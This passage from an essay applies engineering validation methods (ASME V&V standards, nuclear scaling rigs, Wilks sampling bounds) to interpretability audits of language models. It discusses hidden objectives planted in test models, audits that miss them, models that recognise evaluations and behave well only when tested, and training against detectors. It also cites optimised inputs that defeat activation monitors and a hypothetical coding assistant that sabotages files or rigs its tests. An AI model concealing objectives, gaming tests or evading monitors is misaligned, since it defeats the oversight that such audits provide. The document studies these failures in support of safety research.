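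Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that V&V 20 estimates a model's error and does not decide whether the model passes. The tolerable amount of error has to be set separately, for example through V&V 40's assessment of risk. *A General Model Validation and Testing Tool* (2019) discusses the related criterion that artificially widening the uncertainty should not make a model pass more often. It regards adding uncertainty just to pass a test as indistinguishable from scientific misconduct.

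The method applies to one number under one set of conditions. An ASME brochure (2026) describes a supplement, VVUQ 20.1, that combines comparisons across several places, times or variables.

An explanation of a language model can be put through the same calculation if it predicts a number. Suppose an AI interpreter reports that a model adds chocolate to recipes because it believes reward models favour chocolate. Several simulators read the explanation and estimate how often chocolate will appear in a new set of recipe requests. With invented numbers, their average is 60% and their standard deviation is 8 percentage points. The developer then runs 100 requests and finds chocolate in 45 of them, which has a standard error of about 5 points. The prompts are the same on both sides, so there is no input uncertainty. Then

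E = 60 − 45 = 15 and u_val = √(8² + 5²) ≈ 9.4,

and the 95% range for the explanation's error is about −4 to +34 points. The explanation may be right, or it may overstate the habit badly. Thousands more requests would remove most of the 5 but none of the 8, which comes from the vagueness of the English. A vaguer explanation would make the simulators disagree more and so would pass more easily. A developer should therefore set a limit on the width of the range as well as on the size of E.

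Even a precise match would not test the claim about why the model adds chocolate. The model might add it because its training recipes contained a lot of chocolate, and that explanation could predict the same rate.

### Testing one mechanism at a time

Nuclear engineers run a separate-effects test, which isolates one phenomenon, before an integral test of the whole system. The closest equivalent to a separate-effects test in a language model is a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes one part of the computation, leaves the rest alone and records how the output changes.

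Barez and colleagues describe why interventions became important. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers trained small classifiers on activations and found that the classifiers could read out facts such as sentence length or grammatical category. But finding information in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it.

Three scores can summarise how well interventions support a claimed mechanism. Let C be the set of components in the claim and F a measure of the behaviour, such as the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. F(M) is its value in the intact model. F(∅) is its value when the researcher has disabled all the candidate components, typically by replacing their outputs with averages over other prompts. F(C) is its value with only the claimed components working, and F(M∖C) its value with only those disabled. Then

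necessity = [F(M) − F(M∖C)] / [F(M) − F(∅)],

sufficiency = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)].

Both are near 1 if the behaviour disappears without the claimed components and survives with nothing else. Completeness is stricter, because the claimed mechanism must also break in the same way as the whole model. For any subset K of the claimed components, disabling K should have the same effect in the isolated mechanism as in the full model. A score for this is

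completeness = 1 − max |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| / [F(M) − F(∅)],

where the maximum is over all subsets K.

These scores can disagree. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads out of 144, and the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But when they disabled the heads that copy the name to the output, the preference fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over. Those heads would score only about 0.05 on necessity, even though they do much of the copying in the intact model.

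The same circuit without the backup heads might still score well on sufficiency. But if the copying heads were disabled, the full model would keep about 95% of its preference, while the smaller circuit might keep only 10%, so its completeness would be at most 0.15. For an auditor, completeness is the most important of the three scores, because a developer who removes a harmful mechanism needs to know whether a backup will replace it. It also takes the most computation. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only a sample, which can miss the subset where the circuit and the full model differ most.

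High necessity can also mislead, because disabling a component that the model needs for ordinary grammar will stop it sabotaging code along with everything else it does. Researchers can control for this by disabling randomly chosen components of similar size and measuring the effect on unrelated tasks as well. The claim gains support if disabling C removes the sabotage but leaves the rest of the coding intact. Replacing a component's output with an average may also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so it is worth repeating the test with replacement outputs taken from real prompts.

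In some respects, these tests are better than those available to a reactor engineer. The researcher can run an exact copy of the target on identical input, with and without the change, as often as needed. There are no scale effects and almost no measurement error. This part of validation transfers well, but only to findings that propose a mechanism. An audit that reports that there is no concealed objective can't be tested this way because it names no components to disable.

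### Audits of models with planted objectives

An audit's claim that a model lacks an objective can only be checked indirectly, by measuring how often the same audit detects an objective that is present. This is the integral test, and its comparator is a model with a deliberately planted objective.

The best-known example is the blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues first trained a model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, although its training had never rewarded this, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits. This check matters because a planted objective is useless as a comparator if the model doesn't actually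 have it.

Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was or how the training had worked. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose it. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

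The three successful teams had the training data as well as interpretability tools, and the team that failed had neither. Because the data contained documents that described the biases, the results don't show how much of the success came from the autoencoders and how much from an ordinary text search. To find out, the organisers would have needed one team with the weights but no data, and another with the data but no weights.

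The Anthropic project on auditing agents, mentioned earlier for the agent that found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, also tried to automate the blind audit. It gave an investigator agent the tools that the human teams had used. A single investigation found the root cause about 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations. A third kind of agent wrote tests for a behaviour described to it, and its tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from a normal one 88% of the time.

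| Auditor | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Weights, training data, conversation | 3 of 3 |
| One human team | Conversation only | 0 of 1 |
| Investigator agent, single run | Same tools as the human teams | About 13% |
| Investigator agent, pooled runs | Same tools as the human teams | 42% |
| Red-teaming agent | Conversation only | 7 of 10 behaviours |
| Test-writing agent | Conversation and a description of the behaviour | 88% |

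The rows differ in task difficulty as well as in access, so the red-teaming agent's 70% doesn't show that conversation works better than interpretability. Finding a strange behaviour is easier than finding its cause, and testing for a behaviour that someone has already named is easier still.

The gain from pooling also has a limit. If ten investigations each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but whoever reads the ten reports would still have to recognise the right one among eight or nine wrong ones. Experimenters who planted the objective know which report is right, but in a real audit nobody knows, and the wrong reports may be just as persuasive.

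*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger sample than the blind audit, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a concealed political loyalty. The models deny the behaviour when asked about it directly. The researchers gave an investigator agent different sets of tools and compared its success. It did best with tools that used other language models to generate varied prompts for the target. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but some that produced good evidence when tested alone did not make the agent more successful.

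This gap between a tool and the agent that uses it is the reason for running integral tests. A separate-effects test might show that an autoencoder feature corresponds to flattery, but the agent could still ignore or misread it. Success in *AuditBench* also depended on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Behaviours learned from written documents were easier to find than those learned from example conversations, so a single success rate for "planted objectives" would hide a large difference.

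### Clean models and false alarms

Neither the blind audit nor the success rate on 56 models can give a false-alarm rate, because every model tested had a hidden objective or behavior. An auditor who knows there is an objective can keep searching until something looks suspicious, and a tool that always reports flattery would score well on the models that flatter.

False alarms matter most where concealed objectives are rare. Suppose one of the coding assistant's 20 versions has a concealed objective, and the audit flags 90% of versions with one and 20% of versions without. On average, it will flag 0.9 versions with an objective and 3.8 without, so about four in five flags will be false. That rate may be tolerable for triage, but if the flags were used for release decisions, people would probably learn to ignore them.

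A better design is blinded expert review with negative controls, which is the second of five tiers for grading interpretation methods that Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*. Their example is a study of a disease that thickens the heart muscle. An algorithm had proposed pairs of genes that might interact, and heart specialists reviewed pairs without knowing which were the algorithm's best candidates and which were mediocre or random. If the experts find the random pairs just as convincing, their approval of the others is weak evidence.

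A developer could do the same with audits. The auditors would receive a mixture of clean models and models with planted objectives, without knowing how many of each there were. They would have to submit a report on every model, and judges who didn't know which models were clean would compare the reports with the planted objectives. The clean models should have had a similar amount of extra training on harmless material. Otherwise the audit might detect only recent retraining, which every model with a planted objective would have had, as would many clean models in real use.

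### Descriptions that may only repeat the input

Verbalisers, which are language models that describe a target model's activations in words, need a further control. Activations contain a great deal of information about the text that produced them, so a verbaliser might recover the text and then comment on it as any reader could. The comment could be accurate without revealing anything about how the target model processed the text.

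Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* that systems with no access to the target's internals could do well on the benchmarks earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalisers. A capable reader could work out the answers from the input. In controlled experiments, the descriptions also often reflected the verbaliser's knowledge rather than the target's. A verbaliser could therefore score well on such a benchmark without reading any of the target's reasoning.

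Training can encourage the shortcut of recounting the input text. Much of an activation depends on that text, so recounting it is a good way for a natural-language autoencoder to reduce its reconstruction error, which raises its reward.

The simplest control is a text-only baseline. The developer gives an equally capable language model the same text without the activations and asks it the same questions. The text should include everything the target model had processed when the activations were recorded, and nothing later. If the verbaliser answers 80% of the questions correctly and the baseline 78%, at most about 2 percentage points come from the activations.

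A stronger control keeps the text fixed and changes the target. The developer runs identical prompts through a planted-objective model and a clean copy, then has the verbaliser describe both. The text can't explain any difference between the descriptions. If both descriptions mention reward models, they reflect the prompt or the verbaliser's own assumptions. The developer can also change one internal representation directly and check whether the description changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measure of test awareness responded to this kind of steering, which is evidence that the descriptions contain more than the input.

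This makes the earlier Mythos Preview example look less conclusive. The transcript contained both the forbidden macro and the variable indicating that the macro had not been used, so a language model that saw only the transcript might also have written that the target was misleading a grader. The finding would be much stronger if the text-only baseline had not produced it.

### What a high simulator score validates

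The simulator score for feature explanations has some qualities of a good comparison, since it is numerical and can be computed on passages that the explainer never read. Its weakness is in how the passages are chosen.

Most features are active on very little text, so a random sample might contain no examples of a given feature. Scorers therefore often add passages on which the feature is strongly active. Suppose a feature responds only to Python code that reads or writes files, but the explanation says it responds to Python code in general. Suppose also that 2% of words in ordinary text are in Python code, that 0.1% activate the feature, and that the feature is either on or off for each word. If half the scoring sample is words that activate the feature and half is ordinary text, the correlation between predicted and real activity is about 0.98, compared with about 0.22 on ordinary text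 alone.

| Scoring text | Correct predictions of activity | False predictions of activity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words, half chosen because the feature is active | 500 | 10 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 words of ordinary text | 1,000 | 19,000 | 0.22 |

The explanation is equally wrong in both rows. The error doesn't show in the enriched sample because that sample contains so little of the Python code on which the feature does not activate. This may partly explain why explanations with high scores did badly when other researchers checked every text that mentioned the supposed concept. It is also consistent with van der Ben and colleagues' finding that a new sample of passages changed the ranking of features almost completely.

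A high score is therefore a validation result in V&V 20's narrow sense. It measures agreement on one kind of text and is weak evidence of agreement on any other. Scorers could make the score more informative by including near misses, such as Python code that doesn't work with files, and by reporting the result on ordinary text separately. They could also give the simulator explanations that belong to other features, to see how high a wrong explanation can score.

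The score is not evidence about causes, whichever passages are chosen. An auditor who wants to know whether the coding assistant uses that feature to decide when to sabotage a file can test this by disabling the feature and counting the sabotaged files.

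## Extending validation to conditions that were not tested

Disabling a feature and counting the sabotaged files tests a claim on the model in question. Often nobody can run such a test under the conditions that matter, so the finding depends on applicability. V&V 40 grades two applicability factors: whether engineers compared the quantities that the decision depends on, and whether the conditions of the comparison match those of the context of use.

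### A heart pump on the bench and in a patient

*Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan* shows how much these grades depend on the model's stated use. Its heart-pump bench rig pushed a mixture of glycerol and saline through a silicone ventricle fitted with pig valves, while a piston made the ventricle beat. The engineers compared simulated and measured flows for two heartbeat patterns and three pump settings. For the stated use of reproducing the bench experiment, the quantities received the top grade and the conditions received the second-highest.

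If a doctor wanted to use the same simulation to choose a patient's pump speed, the flows would still be the right quantities to compare, but the tested conditions would match the intended use poorly. The bench heart beat about 61 or 68 times a minute, whereas the engineers considered rates from 40 to 120 when they studied the model's sensitivity to its inputs. Even within the tested range, agreement was best at the middle pump speed and worse with the pump off or at its fastest.

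The silicone creates a more serious problem. A living heart contracts more strongly when more blood fills it, which physiologists call the Frank–Starling mechanism, but neither the silicone nor its simulation does this. The pressure of the blood entering the ventricle therefore had surprisingly little effect on the simulated flow, and the study acknowledges that this could be a concern if anyone used the model for clinical guidance. Further tests on the same rig wouldn't expose the omission, because the rig also lacks this mechanism. According to the study, methods for estimating the error due to poor applicability were still under investigation.

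In other cases, the quantity that can be measured differs from the one the model is meant to predict. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone will remodel around a hip implant. Engineers can measure strain in a synthetic bone on a test bench, but synthetic bone does not remodel. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* (Aycock, Battisti and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gap for trials on simulated patients. The simulations produce stresses and pressures, while a clinical trial measures pain, hospital stays and deaths. More often than not, the link between them is only a hypothesis, and researchers then need one set of clinical data to establish it and another to validate it.

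By contrast, *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model* compares a tuberculosis model's output with the concentration of interferon gamma. This quantity is fully relevant because it is an accepted marker of immune response. But the data come from one clinical trial of one therapeutic vaccine, so the conditions only partly overlap with the intended use. The plan therefore sets a medium goal for applicability.

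### From a test rig to a full-size reactor

Nuclear engineers face a wider gap because they run loss-of-coolant tests on rigs much smaller than a power plant. They relate the rigs to the plant using dimensionless groups, which are ratios whose units cancel. If a group has the same value in the rig and the plant, the process it describes has the same relative importance in both.

One such group compares the heat that the fuel produces with the heat needed to boil away the water:

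Π = P t / (M h).

P is the heating power, t the time, M the mass of water and h the heat needed to turn a kilogram of water into steam. In round numbers, a large plant some time after shutdown might have P = 68 megawatts, M = 100 tonnes and h of about 1.5 megajoules per kilogram. Over 1,000 seconds the fuel gives off 68 gigajoules. Boiling all the water would take 150 gigajoules, so Π, the ratio of the two, is about 0.45.

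A rig with the plant's full height but 1/48 of its cross-section, the scale of Japan's Large Scale Test Facility, holds 1/48 of the water, about 2.1 tonnes. If the operators also set the power to 1/48, about 1.4 megawatts, P and M shrink by the same factor and Π stays at 0.45, so the same share of the water boils away in the same time.

Matching this group distorts another. Hot steel walls also boil water, and their contribution depends on the area of steel per kilogram of water, which varies as 1/D for a cylinder of fixed height and diameter D. The rig's diameter is 1/√48 of the plant's, or about 1/6.9. If each square metre of steel gives off heat at the same rate in both, the rig's walls boil off almost seven times as large a share of the water as the plant's walls do.

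No small rig can match every dimensionless group at once, so engineers use the ranking of phenomena described earlier to choose which to preserve, then analyse the distortions caused by the rest. The code has to reproduce the rig's result, including the effect of the rig's excess wall heat, before anyone uses it to predict the behaviour of a plant that has much less. Repeating an accident on rigs of several sizes shows whether the code's error grows with scale.

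Some parts of a reactor can be tested at full size. In the late 1980s, engineers in Mannheim ran the Upper Plenum Test Facility, which had a full-size reactor vessel and main pipes, with injected steam in place of a core. Tests on small rigs had suggested that steam rising around the core would carry off much of the emergency cooling water. In the full-size vessel, water that entered far from the break could run down one side while steam rose up the other. Only the full-size test showed that extrapolating from the small rigs had overestimated the water loss and so erred on the safe side.

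The IAEA bases confidence in accident codes on experimental programmes and on operating records from power plants, including start-up tests, steady running and unplanned events. The operating records cover milder conditions than a pipe break, but they come from full-size plants.

### The inference from planted to natural objectives

Developers who rely on an audit of a frontier model also have to extrapolate. Call an objective natural if training produced it without anyone intending it. The argument from planted objectives to natural ones then runs:

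1. The AI interpreter detects objectives that researchers have planted.
2. A natural objective in a frontier model would have a similar internal representation.
3. The interpreter would therefore detect a natural objective.

Audits of planted-objective models support the first premise to varying degrees, as the success rates in the previous section showed. The second premise serves the same purpose as the scaling analysis. It requires only that the two kinds of objective be alike in the ways that the interpreter's tools depend on. A tool could transfer well if it detects the objective itself, but not if it detects some by-product of the planting.

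In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues found such a by-product in a study of 33 planted models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its unmodified original on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. That average often revealed what the training had been about. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, and its average difference decoded to words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

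An agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only converse with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to training examples that all shared one theme. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace but sometimes also weakened the behaviour they wanted to plant. Ordinary training covers many subjects, so an objective that arises naturally might leave no comparable trace.

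### Equal behaviour, unequal readability

Such results might be due to the strength of the quirk, since a model with a more pronounced quirk should be easier to interpret. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by holding strength nearly constant. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a tendency to mention submarines in military contexts. Within each family, they adjusted the training until nearly all the models showed the quirk at similar rates, usually within six percentage points of a reference model.

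Some models learned from documents or sample conversations, and others from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the most realistic version, the researchers built the quirk into the preference data of the developer's post-training process and reran that stage. They also trained 96 "student" models, which learned a quirk only by imitating the outputs of another model that had it.

They then applied several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator that didn't know the quirk had to identify it from the oracle's answers.

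| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over methods | 41.1% |
| Quirk woven into the developer's preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitation of a trained model, average | 16.3% |
| Imitation of a model trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Changing the order of the training data had little effect, at least for the cake-baking quirk, but the source of the data mattered even when the quirk and training method stayed the same. Minder and colleagues had found dilution effective, but here diluting the training data with an equal amount of unrelated data lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and left it roughly unchanged in four.

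This is strong evidence against the second premise in its general form. Even planted objectives do not resemble each other enough for a detection rate to carry over from one training method to another, so there is little reason to expect it to carry over to objectives that nobody planted. The study is limited because its models had only about a billion parameters and its quirks were benign. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks that arise earlier in training to be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this.

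Planted models can make detection harder as well as easier, so lowering the detection rate measured on them is not always the right correction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour can damage a model. In one published set, training models to answer only yes or no to a question about buying a car left them giving no reasons when asked to explain themselves. If an auditor learns nothing from such a model, the cause may be this damage rather than a well-hidden rule.

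Wang and colleagues also reanalysed 19 of the models from the quirk study with the logit lens, a tool that converts an activation into the words it makes most likely. The quirk was easier to read in models that had kept more of their general ability, with a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. A frontier model whose general ability is intact might therefore be easier to read than a damaged model with a planted quirk. However, 19 models with three quirks are a small sample, and the result comes from the logit lens rather than the oracle.

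So the direction of the error is unknown, and may depend on the tool. This is worse than a large error in a known direction, which a pessimistic assumption like those in Appendix K could cover. If a developer doesn't know whether planted models make the audit look better than it is, the only pessimistic detection rate they can assume is zero.

None of these experiments includes a natural objective. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that when misalignment occurs naturally, researchers often don't know the true answer and can't easily control the other variables. Some of its test models are halfway between planted and natural. One set was trained on examples in which a user states something correct and the model confirms it. These models might then also confirm false statements, although no training example shows this. Researchers therefore know what behavior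 to look for without having trained the model on examples of it, and auditing tools should be tested on more models of this kind.

### A target that can react to the test

If a test rig and a plant match in the relevant dimensionless groups, coolant will flow alike in both, whether or not anyone is analysing it. A trained model, however, may distinguish a test from real use, and its training may already have involved the detector that auditors later apply. Either could make test results a poor guide to real use, even if the model is identical in both.

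Models can recognise tests fairly well when asked. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple human baseline reached 92%. Newer models may well do better. The models in this study were asked to identify tests, but the earlier results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and from OpenAI and Apollo Research suggest that models also recognise tests unprompted and that this can change their behaviour.

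A model that detects a test may behave well only because it is being tested, which undermines behavioural evidence but not necessarily internal evidence. The model may still represent its objective, along with the fact that it is being tested, and an auditor could read both from its internals. Detection may even help the auditor, because a plan to behave well for the examiners is itself evidence against the model.

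A model's recognition that it is being tested would undermine the internal evidence only if it changed what the tool reads. The simplest way this could happen is that the model decides early on that it is in a test and never considers sabotage. Its activations then contain no plan to sabotage, so a tool that reads only activations has nothing to find, even though the disposition remains in the weights. The model might also alter its activations to mislead the tool, but this requires much more than telling a test from real work.

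Developers could measure the effect of test recognition by auditing 50 models with planted objectives twice, once with prompts that look like tests and once with prompts that look like ordinary work. If the audit found 40 objectives either way, recognizing a test would have had no visible effect on the tool's performance. If it found 40 with ordinary prompts and 15 with test-like ones, the tool would depend on the model not recognizing the test. Developers could also suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether the audit then found the other 25. These results would still come from planted models, which may have had no training that rewarded concealment from such tools, so this experiment also relies on the second premise.

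Training against the detector is the more worrying case because it requires no awareness on the model's part. Suppose an audit flags an objective in the coding assistant, and the developer continues training it until the flag disappears. The audit would come back clean whether the training removed the objective or changed it into a form the detector misses. Starting again from an earlier, clean version would be safer, since the new model would not have been trained to satisfy that detector.

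A model can behave harmfully while its activations look harmless to a detector. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, optimised inputs against classifiers that read activations for signs of harm. They could often cut the share of harmful cases caught from 100% to zero, while the attacks still succeeded 90% of the time. Because these attacks deliberately targeted the detector, they don't show that ordinary training has the same effect. An applicability statement for an audit should still include whether anyone has used the tool, or a similar one, to train or select the target model.

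### What stands in for the missing test

Engineers also lack direct comparisons. No one has tested a large pipe break in a full-size plant, and a hip implant reaches patients before anyone can observe ten years of bone growth around it. If regulators accept these gaps, it may seem unfair to require tests on natural objectives with known answers before accepting an audit.

The reply is right that the absence of a direct test can't be disqualifying, but it omits what engineers have instead. The rig contains the same substance as the plant, often at the same pressure, and obeys the same conservation laws, which people have tested in countless other settings. Engineers use scaling theory to identify the ratios that matter and estimate what happens when one of them is wrong. The extrapolation can also fail visibly, as it did when the full-size vessel in Mannheim let through more water than expected.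 Medicine has fewer of these advantages and makes up for some of the gap with evidence from patients. Aycock and colleagues propose testing each submodel separately, including the one that turns stresses into clinical outcomes, before testing the whole simulated trial.

Interpretability would need its own version of a dimensionless group, which would be a measurable property such that two models with the same value are equally easy to audit. The rate at which a model shows its quirk was a natural candidate. Szablewski and colleagues matched this rate closely, but the models still differed widely in how easy they were to audit, which in scaling terms means that other groups remained distorted.

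Wang and colleagues suggest further candidates: general knowledge, conversation quality, and how closely a model's reasoning and activations resemble those of the original. When they retrained 80 of the car-buying models by a gentler method, changes in these measures explained an additional 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens's success changed. This result covers only one of the nine tools they tried.

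They also describe a way to vary the planting by degrees, which could serve as a series of rigs. They blend the weights of the original model, W₀, with those of the planted one, W₁:

W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁.

The behaviour is absent at q = 0 and at full strength at q = 1. Researchers could build such series at several model sizes and plant the same objective at several stages of training. They would then have to predict the audit's detection rate on the next, larger model before running the audit. A record of successful predictions would be stronger evidence than a high detection rate on models of one kind. Sanchez and Yu ask for something similar in the fourth of their five tiers, where a method must succeed on dozens of varied tasks, recover known answers in realistic settings and have a stated area of applicability.

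The counterpart of plant operating records would be natural faults discovered by other means. If users discovered that the coding assistant had been rigging its own tests, the developer could give the saved model to auditors who hadn't heard about the discovery and see whether they found the behavior. Such cases would be the only direct evidence for the second premise. They would also be a biased sample, because they would include only faults that the model failed to hide from users.

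### Why claims of absence suffer most

A report that the coding assistant does have a concealed objective can be credible even if the second premise is false, because researchers can test the finding on the assistant itself. They need the record on planted models only as a reason to take the report seriously.

A claim of absence allows no such follow-up, so all its support comes from the belief that the audit would have found an objective if there had been one, and for a natural objective that belief rests on the second premise. Suppose a fraction s of natural objectives resemble planted ones closely enough for the audit to detect them at its usual rate d, and the audit misses all the rest. The real detection rate is then s × d, which replaces d in the earlier formula for L, the factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds of a concealed objective:

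L = (1 − s d) / (1 − a).

With a false-alarm rate a of 0.1, the invented values below show how the resemblance limits the audit.

| Share that resembles planted objectives, s | Detection rate on planted models, d | L | Odds of a concealed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | Fall 9-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.61 | Fall 1.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 | Fall 1.8-fold |

Perfecting the audit on planted models barely helps in the last row, because L can't fall below (1 − s) / (1 − a). Only evidence about s would help, and developers have almost none. Testing a hundred more planted models of the familiar kind would not add any, much as further tests on the silicone ventricle would not have shown how a living heart responds to filling.

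A developer can still make a narrower claim from a clean audit: that the audit detects 80% of objectives planted by three named methods in models of a given size, that nobody has trained the target model against the tools, and that the audit found nothing in it. A reviewer can check each part of that claim. Concluding from it that the model has no concealed objective requires a judgement about s, and the developer should tell the reviewer so.

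## Uncertainty, margins and how many tests are enough

An audit's reported 80% detection rate for certain planted objectives is estimated from a finite number of tests, so it has some error. Reactor engineers face the same problem with calculated temperatures. They have to decide how many calculations to run and how far below the limit the results must stay.

### Two ways to stay below a limit

A conservative calculation, such as the one Appendix K prescribes, only has to be worse than the truth. For the peak cladding temperature T, the IAEA writes this as

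T_conservative > T_actual.

A realistic calculation tries to be right and comes with an uncertainty u:

T_realistic − u ≤ T_actual ≤ T_realistic + u.

Suppose the conservative calculation for an accident at a plant gives 2,100 degrees Fahrenheit, against the limit of 2,200. The plant passes, but its real margin isn't 100 degrees, because the calculation overstates the temperature by what the IAEA calls "an unknown amount". The calculation also distorts how the accident unfolds, so operators can't base emergency procedures on it.

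Now suppose that the realistic calculation gives 1,700 degrees with a standard deviation of 100. The safety margin is the distance from the upper bound of the calculation, U, to the limit, L:

margin = L − U.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the NRC accepts an upper bound two standard deviations above the best estimate. Here that is 1,900 degrees, which leaves a margin of 300 degrees. The 95th percentile is only 1.645 standard deviations above the best estimate, and the extra distance allows for doubt about the distribution.

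With a standard deviation of 250, the same best estimate would leave no margin. An experiment that reduces the uncertainty can therefore increase the margin without changing the plant. The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods*, a 2013 review standard for a small reactor design, requires the combined uncertainty of the code and its application to be smaller than the design margin.

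In its 1989 guide, the NRC asks for a 95% probability that the plant will stay within the limits. The agency chose that level mainly because it was already standard in similar reactor calculations, and did not derive it from an acceptable amount of harm.

### Why 59 runs suffice

The two-standard-deviation rule depends on the shape of the distribution, which nobody knows for a real plant. In 1941, the statistician Samuel Wilks published a result that avoids this dependence. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced the result to nuclear engineers in the early 1990s.

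The analyst gives each uncertain input, such as decay heat or pump performance, a probability distribution. For each run, the computer draws a random value for every input and calculates one peak temperature. After N runs, the analyst takes the highest temperature as the upper bound.

Let T₉₅ be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. A single run falls below T₉₅ with probability 0.95, and N independent runs all do so with probability 0.95^N. Only then is the highest result too low to serve as the bound. The bound therefore succeeds with probability

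1 − 0.95^N.

The confidence is 0.949 for 58 runs and 0.952 for 59, so 59 is the smallest number of runs that reaches 0.95. Engineers call the result a 95/95 bound. One 95% is the coverage, the share of possible runs that lie below the bound. The other is the confidence that a set of 59 runs will produce a bound with at least that coverage. The formula doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs, so 59 runs are enough for five inputs or fifty.

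The bound varies widely between sets of runs. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, drew 1,000 sets of 59 values from a distribution whose true 95th percentile is about 28. The highest value in a set ranged from 22 to 132. It exceeded the true percentile in about 940 sets, close to the 952 that theory predicts. If an analyst repeats the procedure, the second maximum is as likely to be lower as higher, so an owner who disliked the first answer could try again. The analyst must therefore fix the number of runs beforehand and keep every result.

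The bound also tends to be too high. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) got an estimate of 2.313 from 59 runs when the true value was 1.645. Analysts can reduce the excess by doing more runs and using a lower-ranked result, such as the third highest of 124. Even then, *APR1400 LBLOCA uncertainty quantification by Monte Carlo method* reports a bound nearly 100 degrees Celsius above the true 95th percentile for a large pipe break.

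### What more runs cannot reveal

The formula assumes that the input distributions are correct. Pál and Makai note that engineers usually set these distributions by judgement. If the engineers make a range too narrow, the error will not show up in the runs.

A 95/95 bound also permits rare failures. Pál and Makai propose a test problem in which 1% of the possible states exceed the safety limit. The probability that 59 random runs miss all of those states is 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%. The method is working as designed, since the bound is only meant to cover 95% of the states.

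The code must also be right, and Pál and Makai explicitly do not address how to decide whether it is. In a case from 2011 and 2012, a code may have left out a physical effect. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it ages, so old fuel holds more heat when a pipe breaks. The NRC alerted the industry to this in 2009 and was concerned that Westinghouse's realistic fuel models might not account for it. In December 2011, Westinghouse reported that the effect could raise the peak cladding temperature in one plant's analysis by more than 100 degrees Fahrenheit.

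According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC requests fuel performance info from 11 nuclear plants*, the agency responded by demanding analyses from the 11 Westinghouse clients whose reported peak temperatures were above 2,000 degrees, which left each less than 200 degrees of margin. Lyon (2012) names the methods concerned as ASTRUM and CQD in an NRC staff email, *10 CFR 50.54(f) Letter Courtesy Copies RE Thermal Conductivity Degradation*. ASTRUM takes its upper bound from order statistics, the kind of result Wilks derived, according to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*.

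If a fuel model omits the effect of ageing, every run omits it, so running the code 59,000 times would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution. Engineers call this model-form uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the equations describe the right system. The excess in a Wilks bound may be large enough to cover such an omission, but nobody can rely on this because the excess varies between sets of runs.

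Engineers can deal with an error in a model's form in several ways. If experiments show that a code predicts temperatures 40 degrees too low on average, they can apply a bias correction by adding 40 degrees to its results. If they have to use an equation beyond the conditions in which it was tested, the NRC expects them to judge the effect and include it in the uncertainty. If they can't estimate the uncertainty of one part of the model, they may use a pessimistic bound for that part.

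They can also restrict what the model is used for. The NRC's 1989 guide rejects a code if it can't handle differences in scale and its predictions err on the unsafe side. All these remedies need some data or theory about the error. Lin and Dinh warn that when the available data don't fully apply to the target system, engineers can hardly characterise model-form uncertainty.

### Counting detections

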